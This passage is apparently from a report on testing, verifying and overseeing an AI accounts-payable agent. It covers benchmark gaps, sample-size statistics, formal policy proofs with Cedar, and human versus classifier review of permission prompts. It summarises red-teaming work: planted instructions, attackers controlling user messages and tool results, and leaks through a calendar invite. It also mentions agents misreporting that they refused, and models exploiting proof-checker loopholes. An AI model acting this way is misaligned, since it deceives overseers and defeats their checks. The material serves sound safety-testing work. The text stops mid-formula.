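A tester could skip the design work and use a public benchmark, but passing one may leave large gaps. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured those gaps in three agent-safety benchmarks:

1. They turned each benchmark's unsafe cases into a short list of rules, such as what the agent must confirm before acting, that stopped the agent from failing those cases.
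2. A language model listed realistic sequences of tool calls and worked out how each could go wrong, for example when a search returns two matches and the agent silently picks one.
3. The language model turned these into 500 new test cases per environment, with different users and degrees of delegation.
4. They ran the agent on the new cases with the rules in its instructions and counted the cases that were still unsafe.

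Across 12 environments, more than 20 percent of unsafe behaviours had still not been covered, and the researchers kept finding more as they generated more cases. These cases involved users such as a hurried finance chief who tells the agent not to bother checking back, rather than attackers.

The 20 percent is relative to the cases that one language model generated, so it does not estimate the share of all unsafe behaviour that the benchmarks miss. The figure also depends on a fine-tuned model's classification of which runs were unsafe. But the method of generating cases suits the accounts assistant, because it starts from the company's actual tools and looks for what could go wrong at each step. The tester could use it to choose factors for a covering array, such as whether two suppliers have nearly the same name.

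Methods that search for failures cannot measure how often failures happen, because they pick situations where failure is likely. To estimate a rate, the tester has to draw cases at random from a defined population, such as last year's invoices, and count the failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose the tester runs the assistant *N* times and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure in each run is *p*, the probability of *N* clean runs is

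(1 − *p*)ᴺ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

By the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 clean runs (2,995 by the exact formula) to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 pays a false supplier. The stricter limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs.

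The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or worse, the test would produce 3,000 runs without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. This calculation holds only if the runs are independent, the agent stays the same and behaves in tests as it does in use, and the tester recognises every failure.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. A tester who writes 30 emails and runs each one 100 times has 3,000 runs but has tested only 30 emails. If the assistant either always or never falls for a given email, those runs provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10 percent.

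A good agent can also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. The company could decide in advance to allow one failure, but would then need about 4,700 runs to support the same limit. If it instead changes the assistant's instructions after a failure, it has to start counting again because it is testing a different assistant.

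If an agent is tested only a few times, its true failure rate could be well above zero even if it never fails in the tests. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, planted instructions in simulated office tasks and found no harmful actions by GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. But each model had only 25 runs without a defence, so the upper bound on its failure rate for tasks like these is about 11 percent.

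### Three growth laws

How the number of trials grows with permissions depends on what the company wants to claim. Suppose the assistant can take *k* types of action, one for each tool, and the company wants to meet a limit of one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence.

If the company wants to limit the share of ordinary runs that fail, it can draw 3,000 tasks at random from those its staff give the assistant and let each run use whatever tools it needs. The derivation does not depend on *k*, so 3,000 runs are enough for five tools or fifty. However, rare situations get little testing. If 1 percent of tasks involve a new supplier, the sample contains about 30 such tasks, and even if none of them fail, the failure rate for new suppliers could be as high as 10 percent.

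If nobody knows how often each type of action will occur, the tester can run trials of each type separately and put a joint bound on the total. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an action of type *i* fails. A run that takes one action of each type fails with probability at most *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ. With *N* trials of each type, the probability that they are all clean is

(1 − *p*₁)ᴺ × (1 − *p*₂)ᴺ × … × (1 − *p*ₖ)ᴺ

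which is at most *e* raised to the power −*N*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ). This reaches 5 percent when the sum is about 3/*N*. Limiting the sum to one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials of each type, or 3,000*k* in all.

A company might instead want a separate certificate for each type of action, perhaps because different teams are responsible for different tools. If five certificates share the limit equally, each requires showing a failure rate below one in 5,000, which takes 15,000 trials, or 75,000 for all five. In general, *k* certificates take 3,000*k* trials each, or 3,000*k*² in all.

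| What the company wants to limit | Trials needed | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per run in real use | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The summed risk of all action types | 3,000*k* | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Each type separately, with equal shares of the limit | 3,000*k*² | 75,000 | 108,000 |

These totals assume that no trial fails and that the conditions for the rule of three hold. The joint bound needs fewer trials than separate certificates because the tester can pool trials across tools. If the summed risk were one in 1,000, at least one failure would probably turn up among the 15,000 trials, whichever tool it came from. With separate certificates, the tester has to rule out that much risk one tool at a time.

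If the old results remain valid, adding a sixth tool requires 3,000 more trials under the joint bound and 33,000 more under separate certificates. With separate certificates, the new tool needs 18,000 trials, and each of the five old tools needs 3,000 more to meet its smaller share of the limit. The old results may no longer be valid, however, because the new tool's output could change how the assistant uses the others. A cautious tester would therefore repeat all the trials, and would also draw a new sample of 3,000 runs if the claim is about real use.

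Many teams only want to know whether a change has made their agent worse, which takes far fewer runs. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a fall of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. He recommends checking results as they come in and stopping once they are clear, which cut the number of runs by 78 percent in his experiments. Stopping early saves many runs when an agent is obviously broken, but it cannot shorten the test for a rare failure when no failure occurs, because 1,000 clean runs only support the claim that the failure rate is below three in 1,000.

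### Very low failure rates

Some limits are too strict to confirm by testing. If the accounts assistant makes 300 payments a month, the company would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, of its own clean payments to support a limit of one in 100,000. Simulated payments are faster, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches real invoices and fraud.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability required of software for uses such as flight control. Designers of such software aim for failure rates of around one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers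 find and fix faults, and concluded that these would still require too much testing.

Their argument also applies to combining several imperfect safeguards. If an agent and a separate checking model each failed independently once in 1,000 runs, both would fail together once in a million. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at very low failure rates would take the same impossible amount of testing. The assumption is already doubtful for language models, since an email worded to mislead one model may well mislead another.

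The accounts managers can therefore use testing to support a limit of one in 1,000, and perhaps one in 10,000. For anything stricter, they need a limit in the enforcement layer that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

### Reusing records of past runs

A company that already has thousands of recorded runs might hope to use them instead of new trials. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new agent would perform from records of what an old one did. The standard method gives each recorded action a weight:

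*weight = probability that the new agent takes the action ÷ probability that the old agent took it*

Suppose the old assistant paid unusual invoices immediately 20 percent of the time and otherwise asked a clerk, while the new one would pay immediately 80 percent of the time. A tester can estimate the new assistant's results without running it by taking a weighted average of the old assistant's recorded outcomes. Each immediate payment gets a weight of 4 (80/20), and each question to a clerk gets a weight of 1/4 (20/80).

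This works poorly when there are many actions. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) kept the number of records at 10,000 and raised the number of actions from 10 to 5,000. The mean squared error of the standard method rose more than 300-fold, so a typical estimate was about 17 times further from the truth. Some actions become so rare in the records that a few records carry very large weights.

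Saito and Joachims weight groups of similar actions instead of individual ones, for instance "payment under 100 dollars to a known supplier". With 5,000 actions, this cut the squared error to about a twelfth of the standard method's. The estimate is unbiased only if the features that define the groups capture everything about an action that affects the outcome. For sales recommendations, a small violation of this condition may not matter, and they found that leaving out some features could even improve accuracy. For payments, a group that ignores the account number would treat a payment to a fraudster like any other.

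The weights are a bigger problem in long runs. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that the weights multiply at every step, so they grow exponentially with the length of the run. If each action has a weight of 1.5, a run of ten actions has a weight of about 58. They propose training a simulator on the recorded runs, then letting the new agent act in it one step at a time. This ranked agents correctly in their experiments, but errors can still build up from step to step. Ranking two agents is also much easier than showing that one fails less than once in 1,000 runs.

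Neither method helps much in deciding whether to add a tool. The old assistant had no calendar and no Python, so its records contain no calls to either. The old probability in the weight formula is therefore zero, which leaves the weight undefined. A simulator trained on those records has no examples of what a Python program returns. Past records are more useful for checking a new model with the same tools, or for choosing realistic tasks for new trials.

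### An automated safety-testing system

Automation can now produce test cases far faster than people can write them. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, describe a system called VERA that goes from research papers to finished tests:

1. A language model reads about 800 papers and sorts what it finds into 124 risks, 77 methods of attack and 30 environments, such as email or payments.
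2. The system combines one item from each list into a specific goal, for example exposing a password through a code-hosting service. The full set would have 124 × 77 × 30 = 286,440 combinations, so it samples ten environments for each pair of risk and attack. Removing duplicates and combinations that make no sense leaves 39,078 candidate goals.
3. A language model writes a script that sets up each situation and a program that checks whether the harm occurred. After further filtering, 1,600 cases remain.
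4. Each case runs in three versions: with no attack, with an attacker who writes the user's messages, and with an attacker who can also alter what some tools return.
5. A second agent plays the attacker for up to ten turns and changes its approach when the agent under test refuses.

Feng and colleagues tested attacks on four agent systems, including Codex and Claude Code. The attacks succeeded 90.6 percent of the time when the attacker wrote the user's messages and 93.9 percent when the attacker could also alter tool results. With no attack, the agents completed 70.5 percent of ordinary tasks.

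These rates are far above what the accounts managers should expect. In every case the attacker controls the user's messages, whereas the managers are worried about a stranger who can only send an email. The system also selects its cases and adapts its attacks to cause failures. But the rates are a useful warning that tests with fixed attacks can miss failures. The three models that had no failures in Owiredu-Ashley's tests faced one standard form of planted instruction, and an attacker who can try ten variations is harder to resist.

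The number of cases seems to grow in proportion to the number of tools. The 1,600 cases average about 53 per environment, so a new tool would add about 53 if it counted as one more environment. The growth is proportional because each case has only one risk, one attack and one environment. If every pair of environments needed a test, the number of cases would again grow with the square of the number of tools.

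VERA's median run used 155,000 input tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers pay for), 3,000 output tokens and 11 tool calls. One run in 20 used more than 789,000 input tokens. Feng and colleagues give no costs in money, but at assumed prices of 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens, a median run would cost about 50 cents. At that median cost, running all three versions of each of the 1,600 cases would come to about 2,400 dollars per agent. The actual total would be higher because long runs raise the average above the median.

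### When judging the results costs more than the runs

The price of a run varies enormously. Bhardwaj's own experiments took 7,605 runs and cost 227 dollars, or 3 cents each, and Owiredu-Ashley paid less than 15 dollars for 410. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars. The table applies two prices to the accounts assistant with six tools, and adds the time it would take people to judge the results at two minutes a run:

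| Claim | Runs | At 3 cents a run | At 10 dollars a run | Human judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per run in real use | 3,000 | $90 | $30,000 | 100 hours |
| Summed risk | 18,000 | $540 | $180,000 | 600 hours |
| Separate certificates | 108,000 | $3,240 | $1.08 million | 3,600 hours |

When runs are cheap, paying people to read the results costs far more than the computation. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei identified the same problem in conventional software, where generating 1,000 inputs helps little if nobody can say what the correct outputs are.

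A program can judge the result when a failure leaves a definite trace. For example, the tester can invent a code word, put it in a confidential contract and search every outgoing message for it. VERA first checks what changed in the test environment, then the record of tool calls. It checks the agent's own account only if the text itself is the harm, because an agent may claim to have refused after sending the file. But VERA runs the check only when the attacking agent reports success, so it counts harm that the attacker failed to notice as a safe result.

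Programs also miss whatever their authors did not think of. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's experiments, a defence removed an older model's mail tool, and the benchmark reported that attack success had fallen from 40 percent to zero. But the benchmark checked only for emails, and in one run the agent had passed the information on by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The calendar tool proposed for the accounts assistant is read-only, so it could not be used this way, but a version that could send invitations would need its own check.

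Language models can judge cases that leave no simple trace, with mixed results. Three leading models gave the same severity score as Owiredu-Ashley's program in 86 to 97 percent of 188 runs. They all underrated attacks that escalated over several steps, such as sending a file out and then deleting the original, because they scored only the worst single action. The judge that Sorokin and colleagues chose reached F1 scores of 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. A judge can also be much less accurate on unfamiliar cases. Feng and colleagues trained one that was 93.0 percent accurate on their own cases but 61.7 percent on another benchmark.

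Random mistakes by the judge add a manageable amount of work. If it misses one failure in five, the upper bound becomes 3/(0.8*N), and the tester needs 3,750 runs instead of 3,000. If it raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe runs, people have to read about 38 runs, which takes just over an hour. But no number of extra runs will reveal a kind of leak that the judge always misses, so people still need to read a sample of the runs it passed.

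For the accounts assistant, automated trials are most useful where the enforcement layer cannot help. A program that compares the payee with the supplier records can check a test payment, but it could also block the payment in real use. Confidential text sent to a known supplier is harder to block, because nothing in real use marks the text as confidential. In a test, the code word marks it, so the tester can run thousands of trials without anyone reading them. If the assistant summarises the contract in its own words and leaves the code word out, a person or a language model still has to judge the result.

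The calendar fits this scheme fairly easily. The tester can plant hidden instructions in invitations and code words in private appointments, and reuse the checks on outgoing mail. Python with network access is harder to fit, because a program could send data through any connection it opens, encrypted so that a search for the code word would miss it. There is also no record of how staff would use Python, so the tester would have to guess which tasks to sample, and 3,000 clean runs would support a limit only for tasks like the ones sampled.

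## Proving that the limits hold

Tests can only put an upper bound on how often the agent fails, but a proof can show that the enforcement layer blocks every forbidden call. The proof assumes that the model might request anything, so it holds however an attacker words an email and even if the company changes models.

### What a proof covers

The main claim has the form

*for every call c: if the layer allows c, then c is within the limits*

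For the accounts assistant, the limits might be that every recipient of an email is a known supplier, and that every payment is at most 500 dollars and goes to an account in the supplier records. A layer that blocked everything would also satisfy this claim, so the company needs a second one:

*for every call c: if the job needs c, then the layer allows c*

The developers of seL4, the operating-system kernel mentioned earlier, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". All of the following could happen without contradicting either claim:

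| What goes wrong | Why the proof does not prevent it |
|---|---|
| Someone breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends a false invoice for 480 dollars, and the assistant pays the supplier | The payment is within the limits |
| The assistant mails one supplier's contract to another | The limits cover recipients, not content |
| Someone adds a false supplier to the records | The proof takes the records as given |
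| A supplier treats an email from the assistant as an order and ships the goods | The limits describe calls, not what people do afterwards |
| A Python program contacts the bank directly | The proof covers only calls that reach the layer |

To rule out the last row, the company would also need evidence that the machine running the programs has no other way out. Some of that evidence exists for standard components. The seL4 project has proved that its kernel's compiled code follows its specification, and that the kernel protects data from unauthorised changes and disclosure. Amazon Web Services reports in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that it has verified key parts of Firecracker, the software that isolates the machines on which its customers' agents run.

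### Policies that a solver can check

If a company writes its limits in a simple enough language, a program can prove that they hold. Amazon's Cedar is an open-source language of this kind, and AWS uses it to check agents' tool calls, including their arguments. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action, sometimes only under certain conditions. Like Progent, Cedar blocks any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.

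*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language that leaves out general loops and side effects so that a program can translate policies into logical formulas. An SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare old and new rules, can then look for a request that the policy allows but the limits forbid.

Suppose the company permits an email if its main recipient is a supplier. The solver would find a counterexample, such as a message addressed to Hale Print and copied to a stranger. Once the rule also covers copied recipients, the solver reports that no counterexample exists, which proves that the limit holds for every possible email. It can also cover the payment tool's 7.3 billion possible calls without checking each one.

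Cutler and colleagues designed the translation so that the solver's answer is correct whether or not it finds a counterexample. Answering questions about their example policies took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Galois, a software research company, notes in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that solvers accept only questions in a simple logical language. This restriction makes solvers predictable enough for AWS to run them a billion times a day on the security controls of its S3 storage service.

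Cedar also has a validator, which catches mistakes such as references to nonexistent fields. Its running time typically grows with policy size multiplied by the number of actions. If every new tool adds an action and a rule of similar length, doubling the number of tools quadruples the time. This is computer time rather than labour, so it matters little for an agent with a few dozen tools.

The program that applies the policies has to be correct too. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they combined proof with testing:

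1. They wrote a simplified version of Cedar in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It took 1,673 lines.
2. They proved seven properties of this version, for example that a rule forbidding a request always wins. The proofs took 5,714 lines, and Lean can recheck them in about three minutes.
3. They wrote the production version in another language, Rust, in about 15,700 lines.
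4. Every day, they run both versions on millions of random inputs and look for differences. They also test some parts of the Rust code directly.

Cedar's developers found four bugs while writing the proofs and 21 more through the tests. They did not prove the production code itself correct, because the tools for proving Rust code could not yet handle enough of the language. A company that uses Cedar therefore relies partly on testing, but it doesn't have to repeat the proofs and tests for each new policy.

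### Limits that depend on earlier actions

Cedar decides each request from the information supplied with it. A daily limit on total payments would therefore require another program to keep the running total and pass it to Cedar, and the proof would assume that this total is correct.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies layers that have their own memory. Its example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. One rule in the example limits the total paid to each recipient per day, which would stop the accounts assistant from making twenty payments of 500 dollars.

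A layer can enforce a rule if every violation happens at an identifiable step and the layer can store enough information to recognise that step. To enforce a daily cap, it adds the proposed payment to the day's total so far and blocks the payment if the sum is over the cap. But it cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later and the layer cannot take back a payment that has gone through. Ray proves that, given correct information about each call, the rules a layer can enforce without interfering with permitted sequences of actions are exactly those that meet these two conditions.

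Enforcing a rule can be much easier than analysing it, because the layer that enforces it only has to work out what the next call would do, while a program that analyses it has to consider every possible sequence of calls. For example, a reviewer doing a basic check for mistakes might want to know whether a set of rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that this is undecidable if the rules can use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the difficulty is the same as in Harrison and colleagues' table of rights.

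The question becomes decidable if counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis has a finite number of cases. If each supplier has a separate counter and all suppliers have the same rule, the analysis needs to follow only one supplier. The memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, but the running time could still grow exponentially.

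The accounts managers can stay within this class by starting a new counter each day instead of lowering the old one when a supplier gives a refund. They should also avoid rules that compare one supplier's total with another's, because such rules can make the analysis undecidable again.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Some limits depend on judgements that can't be reduced to a simple rule, such as whether an email contains confidential text. If the layer uses a classifier to make these judgements, the proof can at best bound the probability of a violation.

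Such a guarantee may be worth little, because a layer that blocks everything satisfies it. Ray tested 23 language models as detectors on short descriptions of 97 legitimate and 35 malicious tasks. To guarantee a miss rate of 5 percent or less, every detector had to block everything. The small sample alone would explain this result, because the method used about half of the malicious cases to set each threshold, and its correction for small samples needs at least 19 cases to support a 5 percent limit. With a 10 percent limit, one detector missed 1 percent of the malicious tasks but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate ones.

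Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show how to combine the error rates of several imperfect tools. In their example, an agent removes sensitive text from file A, adds file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

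0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But these events may not be independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive, and file B is sensitive only when file A doesn't leak. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks transfers with a risk of 30 percent or more, it would allow this transfer under the first calculation and block it under the second. The difference can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool on a file twice, the chance that both attempts fail is 1 percent if the failures are independent. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true figure could be 10 percent.

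Finding the exact worst case means considering all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' faster method tracks only individual facts and pairs of facts, so 20 facts take 231 numbers instead of about a million. The result is never lower than the true worst case but can be higher, so the method may block more than it needs to. The method took an average of 221 milliseconds on one set of recorded agent runs and 303 on another, but the researchers used made-up error rates and left out the more complicated runs.

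For the accounts assistant, which reads strangers' mail, the main weakness is the assumption that attackers cannot cause the detector to fail. The bounds also become less useful as runs get longer. If an email draws on 20 files that each have a 5 percent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the layer would always block the email. Python would be harder still because, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can model arbitrary scripts in advance.

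### The cost of hand-written proofs

A solver cannot handle every claim a company might want to prove, especially claims about the code of the enforcement layer. For harder claims, people have traditionally used an interactive theorem prover, which checks each step of a proof but leaves them to write most of it.

seL4 is the best-known example. It has about 8,500 lines of code, and people wrote about 165,000 lines of proof for it. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) corrects the common claim that this took 20 person-years. That figure includes proof libraries that other projects can reuse, and the verification of seL4 itself took 11.

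Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a way to predict such costs. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (individually proved statements) from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. The researchers had found earlier that effort grows in a straight line with the size of the proof. Together, these results give

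*effort ≈ a × s²*

where *s* is the size of the statement and *a* depends on the project. If a proof takes ten days, a statement twice as long would take 40 days.

For an agent, the growth therefore depends on how its owner divides up the claims. The table applies the formula to four possibilities:

| What the company proves | Growth of effort with *n* tools | From 5 to 6 tools | From 5 to 10 tools |
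|---|---|---|---|
| A separate statement of fixed size for each tool | *n* | 20% more | 2 times |
| One statement with a part for each tool | *n*² | 44% more | 4 times |
| A separate statement of fixed size for each pair of tools | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 50% more | 4.5 times |
| One statement with a part for each pair | (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)² | 125% more | about 20 times |

Dividing a statement into *k* equal, independent parts would reduce the effort to 1/*k* of the original, as microkerneldude points out. In practice the parts usually add up to more than the original, and someone must also prove that they work together. microkerneldude doubts that splitting would help with seL4, where nearly everything is connected to everything else. Rules about who may receive mail and how much the assistant may pay are easy to separate, but a rule that confidential text must never reach a stranger is harder because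 it involves every tool that can read or send anything.

There are several reasons not to apply the formula directly to agent policies. It describes proofs that people wrote in one interactive prover, mostly about an operating system, whereas a solver can check many policies without a hand-written proof. It also compares different statements, not the same statement before and after someone extended it. For short statements, fixed effort such as learning the prover may matter more than the squared term. Proof length varies widely too, even between projects with specifications of similar length. CertiKOS, another verified operating system, has 1,400 lines of specification and 95,000 lines of proof, while SeKVM has 1,700 lines of specification and only 24,000 lines of proof.

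### Proofs written by AI

Proof size is now much less closely tied to human effort, because language models can write the proofs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 1.5 million per library, or nine times the length of the hand-written proof of seL4. People would probably have written much shorter proofs, so the number of lines doesn't measure the labour saved.

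Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives a direct estimate of the human work saved. AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from one proof language, Rocq, into Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. At 220 working days a year, that is about 300 times less. But the textbook already stated what to prove, and Theorem Labs made the estimate about its own work.

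Results on seL4 in early 2026 were more modest. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system proved 341 of 660 important seL4 theorems, or 52 percent. An earlier system had proved 27 percent of a different sample. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem that experts proved in three steps but language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of error messages from the prover. Much stronger models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what AI can do now.

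A reviewer does not have to read an AI-written proof line by line, because a program such as Lean can check it. But *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, advises running some tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code. Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks, and a model might exploit a loophole instead of proving what its user wanted. For an enforcement layer, the reviewer should at least read the theorem's statement and the assumptions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

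### Whether the work moves to the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but an experiment with Cedar supports it.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, built a system that turns written requirements into a Cedar policy:

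1. A language model breaks the requirements into small logical conditions, and a person or another model approves each one.
2. A program combines the conditions into "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow.
3. A language model writes the policy.
4. A solver checks the policy against the floors and ceilings. If a check fails, the model receives the result, with a counterexample if there is one, and tries again.

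When the researchers supplied the floors and ceilings, the system produced a policy that passed every check in all 221 tasks, at an average cost of less than 5 cents per task. They then gave it 200 written requirements for which they already had the correct policies, and it had to work out the floors and ceilings itself. It finished 197 policies, all of which passed their checks, but 19 did not match the correct policy. In all 19 cases the floors or ceilings were wrong, and in 16 of them the only fault was that a floor required access that the correct policy denied.

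In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants the members of her band to be able to download her album. If the system records "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, members of any band can download it. No later check would catch the mistake, because every check relies on the same definition. The accounts assistant could have the same problem with "approved supplier" if the company had approved some suppliers only for another department.

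The error rate of about 10 percent may not apply to real companies, because the written requirements were more explicit than most real documents and probably made the task easier. Language models also did the reviewing, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors people would catch or how long they would take. It does show that a policy can cost almost nothing to write and check while the specification still contains mistakes.

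The number of checks grows slowly. AutoCedar needs a floor for each way of allowing an action and, if the requirements list every permitted use, a ceiling for each action. It also checks, for each action, that the policy never causes an error. If each of the accounts assistant's five tools has one permitted use, that makes 15 checks, and adding a calendar would make 18. When a requirement changes, reviewers have to reapprove only the conditions that depend on it.

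The three extra checks for the calendar might all pass even if the specification still allowed the leak of private appointments described earlier. With Python, the company could prove that programs connect only to approved addresses, and the specification for that proof might take only a few lines. Specifying what the programs may send to those addresses would be much harder, because the specification would have to cover any program the assistant might write.

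## Reviewing actions while the agent runs

If a company can't write a precise limit for something, such as what a Python program may send to an approved address, somebody can still check each action before it takes effect. Unlike a proof, this check costs time every day the agent runs. The daily cost is

*actions per day × share sent for review × cost of each review*

Suppose the accounts assistant handles its 300 monthly payments over 20 working days, or 15 a day. For each payment it makes five tool calls: it reads the mail, searches the files, looks up the supplier, schedules the payment and emails a confirmation. As before, a clerk reviews only the payments, at two minutes each. The table shows what happens if the assistant also makes one calendar or Python call per payment and the clerk reviews every Python program.

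| Permissions | Actions per day | Share reviewed | Reviews per day | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 75 | 20% | 15 | 30 minutes |
| With the calendar | 90 | 17% | 15 | 30 minutes |
| With Python | 90 | 33% | 30 | 60 minutes |

Python adds both actions and reviews, while the calendar adds only actions, because reading it changes nothing outside the model. The total number of reviews is the sum of the reviews for each tool, so it grows linearly with the number of tools if new tools are used and reviewed about as much as the old ones.

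Python may also make each review more work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. The paper points out that a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the script. Two minutes would rarely be enough to read that code.

The first term can get large for coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. Each of the other 720 would interrupt the user for approval, which at 16 seconds each would take more than three hours in total.

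### How well people review

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether people notice dangerous actions among routine ones. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that Claude Code uses in auto mode.

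The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands and the classifier blocked 89 percent. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Having people like them review the commands it allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, though they might have done better with fewer prompts to read.

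The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is called approval fatigue, and it happens because people stop reading prompts closely after seeing many harmless ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may also reflect pressure to deliver work, so they aren't good evidence that people trust the agent.

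Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, which may have made them less careful than real users. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, though most prompts were probably for harmless actions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to the classifier alone.

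People did much better in three other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny office tasks. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game.

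| Experiment | Prompts that people should have blocked | Share of those they blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 67% |

The experiments differ in many ways, including how clearly the prompts described each action, so the table does not prove that people miss more when danger is rare. But the pattern is plausible, and false invoices are also rare, so a clerk who approves 15 good payments a day may be closer to the first row than to the last. People can also reach a high detection rate by blocking too many safe actions. In Wauters's game, 35.2 percent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

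If people tire, sending them more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. After *ℓ* reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

1 − 0.02 × (*ℓ* − *C*)

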